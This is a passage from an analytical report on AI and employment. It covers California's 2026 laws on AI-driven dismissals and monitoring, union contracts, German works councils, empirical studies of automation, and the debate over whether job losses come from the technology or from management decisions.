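The thresholds also leave out many of the cuts that AI seems to cause. Commonwealth Bank's cut of 45 customer service jobs would have fallen just short. A site of 1,000 people that shed a fifth of its jobs evenly over four years would also fall short, because it would lose only about four a month. Reuters (2026) noted that such gradual changes may not trigger the law even when they add up to a large loss of jobs.

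The original bill would have covered more of them. It required 90 days' notice and applied once 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less, were losing their jobs, according to the law firm Ogletree. It also required employers to give notice when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Legislators replaced that duty with a state report on AI and hiring, due by January 2028, which may simply summarize existing research. The duty they removed was the part of the bill that best matched the evidence, because payroll records suggest that young workers have lost out mainly through reduced hiring.

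### Replacing staff

A few laws reserve certain work for people. Merchant reports that earlier in September 2026, Newsom signed one that prevents California State University from replacing its teaching staff with AI and another that requires public school employees and contractors to be human. The batch of 30 September included a law that lets doctors and other licensed clinicians use their own judgement when an AI tool is part of a patient's care. Developers of such tools must also take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Another law stops lawyers from handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI.

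Rules like these protect the person's role more reliably than they protect the number of jobs. If AI marking lets each lecturer teach 125 students instead of 100, a department can teach the same 1,000 students with eight lecturers instead of ten. If it leaves two posts vacant when people retire, it can plausibly say that AI has replaced nobody. A clinician's right to overrule a tool may also offer little protection if nobody on the ward has time to question it.

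Unions had asked Newsom to sign nine AI bills and said his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's union federation, said unions still had work to do on AI in health care.

### The employers' case

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It did so even though the new laws are more targeted than SB 7, which Newsom vetoed a year earlier. At the time of that veto, the chamber had criticised SB 7's "sweeping approach" and asked for something more targeted (CalChamber, 2025).

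Employers' best argument against SB 947 is that it is vague. The bill doesn't define when reliance on software becomes "primary", and its definition of a decision system includes statistical modelling and data analytics. Calculators and databases are excluded, but a spreadsheet that ranks sales staff by a weighted formula might count. A cautious employer will document every case, while a less careful one will decide that the manager's opinion was the primary reason and do nothing. Compliance could therefore cost careful employers the most, although they need the law least.

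Some complaints about these laws fit earlier drafts better than the final versions. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) warned that AB 1883 would severely restrict tools that monitor productivity or access to a site. The final text bans these tools only if they use AI to read emotions or if they collect nerve data. The bureau also said that employees could sue. The text gives enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors but lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, so a court may have to decide whether employees can sue.

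Overlapping rules add to the cost. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* reports that California's privacy agency and its Civil Rights Council both finalised rules on automated decisions in 2025. An employer that follows SB 947 can skip similar notices under other state laws, but not the notices that the privacy agency requires.

A less obvious objection is that SB 947 adds checks on software but not on supervisors who hold grudges. If a system that rates all 400 of an agent's calls is more accurate than a manager who hears four, making the system harder to use could lead to more unfair dismissals. But employees can usually argue with a supervisor who has misjudged them, whereas many never learn that a score was wrong, so there is a reasonable case for requiring employers to explain the score.

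### Union contracts

The best-known AI clauses are in the contract that Hollywood's screenwriters won in 2023 after a 148-day strike. The contract, which ran until 1 May 2026, barred studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. Studios had to disclose when material they gave writers came from AI, and writers could use AI only with the company's consent.

The clause on pay was probably the most valuable. A screenwriter earns less for rewriting a script than for writing an original one, so a studio could have saved money by generating a bad first draft with AI and hiring a writer to rewrite it. Under the contract, AI text did not count as source material and could not lower the writer's fee or credit. Translators had no such clause, and agencies pay them a lower rate for correcting machine drafts. The contract did not require studios to commission a set number of scripts,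 though, so it protected the terms of writers' work more than the amount of it.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts negotiated a six-year contract, running to September 2030, that rules out fully automated terminals. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment, but reportedly have to add at least one worker for each new crane. A software company could in principle accept a similar rule for generative AI, but it would be harder to enforce because a union can't count AI agents as easily as cranes.

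By striking, dockworkers can close a port and screenwriters can stop most new television. Helpdesk workers have much less power if a chatbot could partly cover their work during a strike, and most US workers have no union. SB 947 gives unions some extra room to negotiate, since a union contract can replace the law if the contract clearly waives it and includes its own protection from algorithmic management.

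### Works councils in Germany

German workers can bargain over software without striking. Staff in workplaces with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council to represent them to management. Since 1972, works councils have had a say over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The law refers to equipment "designed" for monitoring, but courts apply it to anything capable of monitoring, which includes most office software.

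A German employer that wants AI to rate every customer call must tell its works council about the plan in good time. Under a 2021 reform, the council can bring in an expert on AI at the employer's expense. The two sides then negotiate over who sees the ratings, how long the employer keeps them and whether it may use them in a dismissal. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The employer may not go ahead in the meantime.

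Councils have weaker rights over jobs. They can negotiate compensation for large layoffs but can't forbid them. They also don't control all staff use of AI. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT voluntarily through their own accounts. The employer could not see the data in those accounts, so the council's right over monitoring did not apply. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces has a council, although large employers usually have one.

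### Evidence on what these rights change

Workers have used their rights to change employers' decisions in some cases. Commonwealth Bank reversed its redundancies after a union challenged them, and Uber lost a court case in Amsterdam. But the cases workers win get more attention, so they are weak evidence of what happens in an ordinary workplace.

A study of German employers by Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found that workplaces with a works council had less digital technology than similar ones without. This supports the employers' claim that councils' rights slow adoption. But where many people did physically demanding jobs, councils seemed to encourage adoption, perhaps because the machines took over work that hurt people. The data come from 2016, and workplaces that elect a council may differ in other ways.

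Research on workers' seats on company boards has a better design. In 1994 Germany abolished the requirement for some newly founded companies but kept it for older ones, which let Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compare otherwise similar firms. Firms with worker directors invested more in buildings and machinery and outsourced less, while wages hardly differed. This suggests that giving workers board seats does not necessarily reduce investment. But a board seat is not the same right as a say over monitoring software, and the study did not cover AI or dismissals.

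The closest evidence on AI itself comes from a 2022 OECD survey of workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Workers whose employers consulted staff about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. Employers that consult staff probably also treat them better in other ways, so consultation may explain only part of the difference.

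Protecting existing staff may also make it harder for newcomers to find work, which is one possible reason why Meng and Chen found a larger decline in young workers' employment where union membership was higher. A ban on dismissals would probably affect newcomers in this way unless the agreement also covered hiring, as the dockworkers' rule on cranes does.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the screenwriters' clauses changed how many writers studios hired or what they earned. California's laws haven't taken effect yet. Researchers could compare dismissals in California and neighbouring states before and after July 2027, but employers don't have to report how many decisions their software influenced or how often a reviewer rejected its result.

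## Whether the technology or the management decision is the cause

Laws that restrict dismissals or monitoring help workers only if employers could have acted differently. Some people think that once AI does a task more cheaply, competition forces managers to use it. Others attribute the effects on workers to managers, to the companies that design and finance the tools, or to the laws and unions that determine which options an employer has.

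### What counts as a cause

A factor is a cause of an outcome if changing only that factor would have changed the outcome. Suppose a chatbot takes over a fifth of the work of a 100-person support team, and the manager cuts 20 jobs. Without the chatbot, the manager would have needed all 100 people. With the chatbot but a different manager, who used the spare time to answer customers faster, all 100 would have stayed. Removing either the chatbot or the decision would have prevented all 20 job losses, so each caused all of them. The losses therefore can't be divided into a percentage caused by the technology and a percentage caused by the decision.

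Comparing many employers can give better evidence of the cause than studying one. If 100 similar teams get the same chatbot, and half cut 20 jobs each while the rest cut none, the employers' decisions explain the difference. If all 100 teams cut about 20 jobs each, managers still made the decisions, but replacing one manager with another would have changed little. Researchers can also compare different tools at similar employers. If the more capable tool leads to more job cuts regardless of who is in charge, its capability explains the difference.

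The answer also depends on the period considered. If a manager puts off job cuts for five years, staff who are five years from retirement can keep working until they retire, even if the jobs are eventually cut.

### The argument from capability

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, take the most uncompromising position. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical limits and economic incentives determine which technologies people build, and they call the choice between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them "a false choice". They cite how often inventors reach the same result independently, as when Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, an ocean apart, discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. They expect AI to assist workers only while its abilities are limited. A person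 with a better vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, they argue, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms.

Barnett and colleagues' examples are good evidence that someone will build a useful technology, but weaker evidence about what happens to the people who work with it. Two smelters could use the same process and have very different hours, wages and accident rates. They also concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, which is most of what unions and legislators are asking for.

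Their nuclear power example also limits their argument. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric power work about as well for nearly the same price. By the same reasoning, employers can restrict AI wherever people do the work about as well at nearly the same cost. A tool that raises output by 15% is much easier to turn down than one that does the whole job for a tenth of the wage.

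Mechanize benefits if people believe that automation is inevitable, and its essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replied that people can steer technology by developing some kinds sooner than others. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, was more sympathetic, agreeing that how a society produces things largely predicts what it is like, but noted that the essay gives no evidence that full automation will turn out well.

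### Over-automation in a competitive market

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the argument from competition mathematically. In the model, several identical firms each decide what share of their tasks to hand to AI. Each automated task saves a firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. As a firm automates more tasks, the next ones become steadily harder to automate, at a rate *k*. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, so each automated task also reduces demand for the whole industry's products by *ℓ*.

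A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving, but if there are *N* firms it bears only 1/*N* of the lost demand. Its most profitable share of automated tasks is therefore

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k*

whereas the share that would maximise the firms' combined profits is (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with AI that costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers who recover 30% of their lost income, and workers who spend half their income on the industry's products. With these figures, *s* is 70% of the wage and *ℓ* is 35%. The table shows the results if *k* equals the wage.

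| Firms in the industry | Tasks each firm automates | Share that would maximise combined profits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 53% | 35% |
| 5 | 63% | 35% |
| Very many | 70% | 35% |

In one model, when many firms compete, they automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group, and both owners and workers lose. Better AI widens this gap. Firms can't solve the problem by agreeing to automate less, because each would gain by breaking the agreement.

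The gap also grows in proportion to the share of their income that workers spend on their own industry's products, and half is far too high for any single industry. If software workers spend 1% of their income on software, the firms as a group would do best at 69.3%, almost the same as the 70% they choose. The result matters more if many industries automate at once, because workers laid off in one industry also buy less from the others.

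The model also doesn't show rivals forcing a reluctant manager to cut jobs. In its basic version, the most profitable amount of automation for a firm doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so managers would automate just as much if nobody else did. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Block's job cuts as evidence that firms are racing towards the cliff. But when Jack Dorsey announced the cuts, he said Block's business was strong, so he probably had some room to act differently.

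### How much freedom a manager has

A manager who turns down AI comes under pressure when rivals use it to cut their prices. Suppose a firm and its rivals all charge $100 for a product that costs each of them $95 to make, including $57 in wages. If AI saves the rivals 2% of their wage costs and they pass all of it on to customers, the price falls to $98.86, and the firm without AI still makes $3.86 on each sale. If AI saves them 10%, the price falls to $94.30 and the firm loses 70 cents on each sale. At 30% it loses $12.10 and can't survive for long without changing something.

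Generative AI saves about 2% of US working hours, so most managers are probably still in the comfortable part of this range. Rivals also seldom pass on the whole saving at once, and customers don't all leave as soon as someone offers a lower price. Some managers are not in the comfortable part, because savings are much larger in work such as customer support.

The Copilot study suggests that firms were under little competitive pressure to buy the tool in its early years. Many waited for a routine contract review on GitHub's schedule, which managers would be unlikely to do if they thought a few months' delay would lose them business. By mid-2025, 38% of the firms still hadn't bought it.

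Managers also have some choice in how to use the time AI saves. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said "companies have a choice" between doing the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, and doing more with the same resources, which "requires creativity". In a January essay that Fortune (2026) quoted, he urged AI companies to steer customers towards the second option, but wrote that the market "will inevitably produce both eventually".

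One firm can choose growth more easily than a whole industry can. Suppose every firm in an industry raises output per person by 25%, but customers buy only 10% more in total. The industry then needs 12% fewer people (1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88). A manager who decides to grow can keep everyone, but only by taking customers from a rival that then needs even fewer staff. In that industry, managers' decisions affect which workers lose their jobs much more than how many do.

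### The argument that managers decide

The idea that managers use machines to control workers is much older than generative AI. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that employers gain by separating the planning of work from doing it, and by splitting jobs so that they pay skilled wages only for the skilled parts. Suppose a 40-hour job includes ten hours that need an expert paid $60 an hour, and someone paid $20 an hour could do the rest. Having the expert do the whole job costs $2,400 a week, while splitting it costs $1,200. AI makes such splits easier. For example, a translation agency can have a machine write the draft and pay a translator less to correct it.

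David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) describes how managers chose between two ways of automating machine tools after the Second World War. One recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back, which left the machinist in charge of the program. The other, numerical control, let office staff write the program. Industry chose numerical control, and Noble argued that this was in large part because managers wanted to take control away from machinists. But numerical control could also cut complicated shapes that a machinist could hardly guide by hand, and the US Air Force wanted these for aircraft. What the technology could do therefore explains at least part of the choice.

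Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, makes a similar argument about AI. According to *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted, and he sees bosses using the technology as leverage to deskill and destabilise them. The interviews are good evidence of how some employers behave, but workers whom AI has helped had less reason to talk to him.

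The writer Cory Doctorow argues that what a machine does matters much less than "who the machine does it for and who the machine does it to" (Doctorow (2026), in *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*). He uses this to explain why some people love AI at work and others hate it. He calls a person whom a machine assists a "centaur" and a person who assists a machine a "reverse centaur" (*Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*). A programmer who asks a chatbot to explain an error is a centaur, while an agent who has to read out whatever the software suggests is a reverse centaur, even if both use the same software.

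Doctorow also argued in Pluralistic's *AI can't do your job* (2025) that AI cannot do workers' jobs, but that an AI salesman can convince their bosses to replace them with it. Miessler replied in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* that Doctorow misunderstands what AI can already do. Miessler seems right about a growing number of tasks. At Salesforce, for example, AI agents took on half of the support conversations. Doctorow's description fitted Commonwealth Bank well, however.

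Critics can fault managers for cutting jobs whether or not AI can do the work, but for different reasons. If it can't, the manager has made a mistake that testing the tool first would have prevented. If it can, cutting the jobs may well be profitable, and the complaint is that the owners keep the gains. Doctorow's question of whom the machine works for is relevant in both cases.

The timing is hard to explain if managers are the cause, though. Managers wanted lower wage bills and more control in 2019 too, so something else must have changed for junior hiring to fall mainly in coding-heavy jobs after firms bought Copilot. The tool is the obvious candidate. The exception is AI-washing, where an employer blames AI for job cuts it would have made anyway.

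### What the Danish and Copilot studies can separate

Danish employers had different policies on similar chatbots, and those policies seem to have changed how people worked, but not their pay, their hours or the number of jobs. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 may have saved too little time for any manager to cut many jobs.

Raymond and Dillon come closer to the test of changing one factor and holding the rest fixed, because the contract reviews affected, for reasons unrelated to hiring, when firms bought Copilot. However, they isolate the effect of adoption, which includes everything managers did afterwards. Buying Copilot and hiring fewer junior engineers were both management decisions. The study can't show what would have happened if a firm had bought the tool and kept to its hiring plans.

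An average also doesn't show how much employers differ. Raymond and Dillon estimate that hiring fell by an average of 29% at firms that adopted the tool because of a review. That could mean that every firm cut its hiring by 29%, as we would expect from the capability argument. It could also mean that half of them cut it by 58% and the rest changed nothing, in which case the outcome depended on managers' decisions. The study does show that the cuts fell mostly on junior coding jobs, which suggests that the tool determined which jobs were at risk.

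Separating the effect of the technology from that of the management decision would take an experiment that varies both, and nobody seems to have run one. A company with 200 offices could give a randomly chosen half of them an AI tool. In each half, it could let managers at 50 offices reduce hiring and require the other 50 to keep to their hiring plans. If offices that had the tool and kept hiring found profitable work for the new people, the reductions elsewhere were management's choice. If the new people had little to do, the tool had left managers with fewer good options.

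### The argument that developers and investors decide

Managers can buy only the tools that developers have built. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the people who direct innovation choose whether it replaces workers or makes them more useful, and that workers have gained when they had enough power to influence that choice. With David Autor, they apply this argument to AI in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They attribute the emphasis on automation to the incentives of developers and the firms that buy from them, research that tends to follow existing paths, and a widespread ideology in favour of automation.

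Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by whether they automate tasks, make workers more productive, make machines more productive, spread expertise to less skilled people, or create new tasks that need human expertise. They consider only the last kind clearly good for workers. This is stricter than the usual advice to build AI that assists people. The call-centre assistant helped novices catch up with experienced colleagues, but if anyone can do the job well after two months, experience is worth less. Copilot assisted programmers, but firms still hired fewer beginners.

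The economist Joshua Gans objected that the paper doesn't make clear what pro-worker AI is. In practice, a developer often can't tell in advance whether the tool it is building will be pro-worker. Software that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work, for example, creates new tasks for nurses but also makes doctors' expertise less scarce.

Doctorow thinks that investors' expectations push AI developers towards replacing workers. He says that AI companies promise investors that employers will fire workers, keep half of their salaries and give the AI companies the rest (quoted in Willison, 2025). Employers spend far more on wages than on software, so developers do have this incentive. But competition between AI companies should reduce their share, and some of the saving may go to customers.

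Developers often answer that someone else would build the technology if they didn't. In *Stop calling it inevitable*, Hoque borrows an analogy from Cohen and compares this to a kidnapper arguing that children should be with their parents, so the parents should pay the ransom. The argument is valid, but the kidnapper created the problem. Hoque says of the heads of AI companies who warn of mass job losses that "they are the force". Still, if one company stopped and its rivals carried on, most employers would hardly notice, so the analogy fits the industry as a whole better than any single company.

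A more serious objection to this position is that the same general-purpose model can be used to replace people or to assist them. In the school trial, a chatbot harmed learning under one set of instructions but not under another, and employers can write such instructions themselves. Buyers of the machine tools in Noble's history had much less freedom. But developers still decide which abilities to work on, as Meta did when it recorded its staff to train agents that would do most of the work.

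Dutch data offer some evidence that the kind of tool matters. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) uses records of what 35,567 firms spent on automation between 2000 and 2016, including self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. It identifies years in which a firm's automation spending, as a share of its costs, was at least three times its usual level. It then compares staff who had been at those firms for at least three years with similar staff at firms that automated five or more years later.

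In the fifth year, 12.5% of staff at the automating firms left, compared with 8.8% at the other firms. In the published version, Bessen and colleagues put the average loss over five years at 9% of one year's earnings, mostly because people spent time out of work. According to the 2020 version, benefits offset only about 15% of the loss. But staff at firms that spent unusually heavily on computers, which people can program for many purposes, suffered no such losses.

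This result fits the view that tools built to take over tasks do more harm than tools built for general use. But employers chose which tools to buy, and a manager who wanted fewer staff would have bought automation. Bessen and colleagues also left out firms that had recently gained a new top earner, a sign of new management. The income losses shrank somewhat but remained. New managers may explain some of the harm, but not most of it.

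### The argument that institutions decide

Under the heading "Technology doesn't decide – management does", a 2025 commentary by the think tank CEPS credits the economic historian Robert Heilbroner with the view that people, organisations and institutions decide what to do with machines. But Heilbroner's 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?* answered its title question with a qualified yes. He thought technology had the most influence in market economies with few ways to steer it. If he was right, employers under different laws should use the same machines differently.

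In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues studied industrial robots in 402 German districts from 1994 to 2014. Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs, but local service jobs grew by about as much. Just over half of the manufacturing loss came from people who entered the labour market after 1994 and started their careers elsewhere. Existing manufacturing workers became more likely to stay with their employer, mostly by moving to another occupation there, which tended to pay better. Those who had to leave lost earnings.

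Raymond and Dillon note that automation displaced existing workers in the Netherlands, while robots in Germany shifted the burden onto young people. They think Copilot's effect looks more like the German one. The comparison alone can't show that German law and works councils explain the difference.

Dismissing permanent staff is also costly for Dutch employers, which Bessen and colleagues give as one reason the losses built up slowly. The Dutch data cover many kinds of automation, while the German data cover only robots. The studies also look at different people. Bessen and colleagues followed workers who already had jobs, so they could not see young people whom automating firms never hired. They found no losses among staff with less than three years' service, but firms may have hired some of those people with the new technology in mind. Young people in the Netherlands could therefore also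 have lost out on jobs without appearing in the results.

The firms in the Copilot study employ 38% of US programmers. They adjusted by hiring fewer beginners, even though US law makes most dismissals easy. Employers may prefer to cut hiring even where the law doesn't require it, because this avoids severance pay and upsetting the remaining staff.

Germany and the US can be compared more directly, because Dauth and colleagues copied the method of an earlier American study of robots. The loss of manufacturing jobs was about half as large in Germany, and new service jobs made up for it, which didn't happen in the US. Similar machines therefore had different effects in the two countries. Laws may be part of the reason, but so may Germany's car exports, which gave its factories more customers.

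Dauth and colleagues also compared German regions with strong and weak unions. Where unions were stronger, robots increased the number of workers who stayed at their original plant by twice as much, and the total loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third as large. But the researchers warn that these regions may differ in other ways. The estimates are also imprecise, and the difference in how many workers stayed could easily be due to chance.

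Protecting existing workers can also hurt newcomers. In a study of US local labour markets since 1980, Huetsch found that where more of the workers exposed to automation belonged to unions, young people's wages and employment fell more relative to those of older workers, and total employment in the exposed jobs fell faster. He argues that when layoffs are expensive, firms stop hiring before the machines arrive. In Germany, young people lost fewer manufacturing jobs where unions were strong, although this estimate is imprecise too. This may be because works councils can negotiate over how work is reorganised as well as over dismissals.

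### Whether more capable agents leave less choice

AI agents are harder for firms to refuse than simpler tools. A tool that saves 2% of wages barely affects a firm's margin, but an agent that does a third of the work could put firms that don't adopt it out of business. Agents also make managers less dependent on their staff. An employer still needs the cooperation of programmers who use AI assistants, but has less reason to bargain with them if agents could do most of the work.

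The more labour AI saves, the more a firm can share with its workers. If output per hour rises by 2%, the firm can shorten a 40-hour week by about 47 minutes without producing less. If output per hour doubles, it could halve the week at the same pay, provided that the AI costs little and the price of the firm's product doesn't fall much. But competition could pass most of the gain to customers before workers get any of it. A rule that binds every competitor, such as a limit on working hours, would stop them from undercutting a manager who shares the gain with workers, though it wouldn't stop rivals in countries without the rule.

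It is not yet clear which effect is stronger, because the Danish and Copilot studies mostly predate agents. Researchers could test the argument from capability as agents improve. If it is right, similar employers should become more alike in how many people they hire and what they ask of workers. If employers with the same agents still differ widely after several years of competition, managers and institutions have more influence than Barnett and colleagues think.

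### What each position implies for remedies

Removing any one necessary cause prevents the outcome, so governments can act on whichever is easiest to change without settling who deserves most of the blame.

If the job losses result from what AI can do rather than from management decisions, governments can do little except help the people affected. Fortune reported in May that Amodei and Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, both supported some form of wage protection and government-funded retraining. Dimon's model was the US programme for workers who lost their jobs after the North American Free Trade Agreement, but he admitted that it hadn't worked because the benefits were too hard to get.

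Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose changing firms' incentive to automate by taxing each automated task by the amount of demand that rivals lose as a result. In their model, a universal basic income would support people but leave that incentive unchanged, while retraining or giving workers shares in the firm would only partly reduce it. With many firms and their illustrative figures, the tax would be 35% of the wage, but it would be 0.7% if workers spent only 1% of their income on their industry's products. A government would also have to define an automated task, which is hard when an AI assistant helps 100 people do the work of 125.

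If management decisions are the cause, the remedies are measures that change those decisions, such as union agreements, a right to challenge a dismissal, and consultation with workers before a tool is introduced. Managers who overestimate AI may only need to test it before cutting jobs. These remedies work best where the employer has some financial slack. They would do little at a firm whose rivals have already cut their prices below its costs.

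Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine ways to change which tools developers build, including public investment in AI for health care and education, tax reform, stronger antitrust enforcement, and intellectual property rights for workers over their expertise. Such rights would have given Meta's staff something to bargain with when the company began recording their work. But employers could still hire fewer people because of a tool designed to help workers, so employers' use of the tools would still need rules.

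The institutional position favours rules that bind all competing employers, and the German and American evidence suggests that the details of those rules matter greatly. A rule that only makes layoffs expensive gives employers a reason to stop hiring, as Huetsch found. An agreement that also covers retraining and the number of new recruits would spread the burden more evenly between existing staff and job applicants, though an employer could still expand elsewhere.
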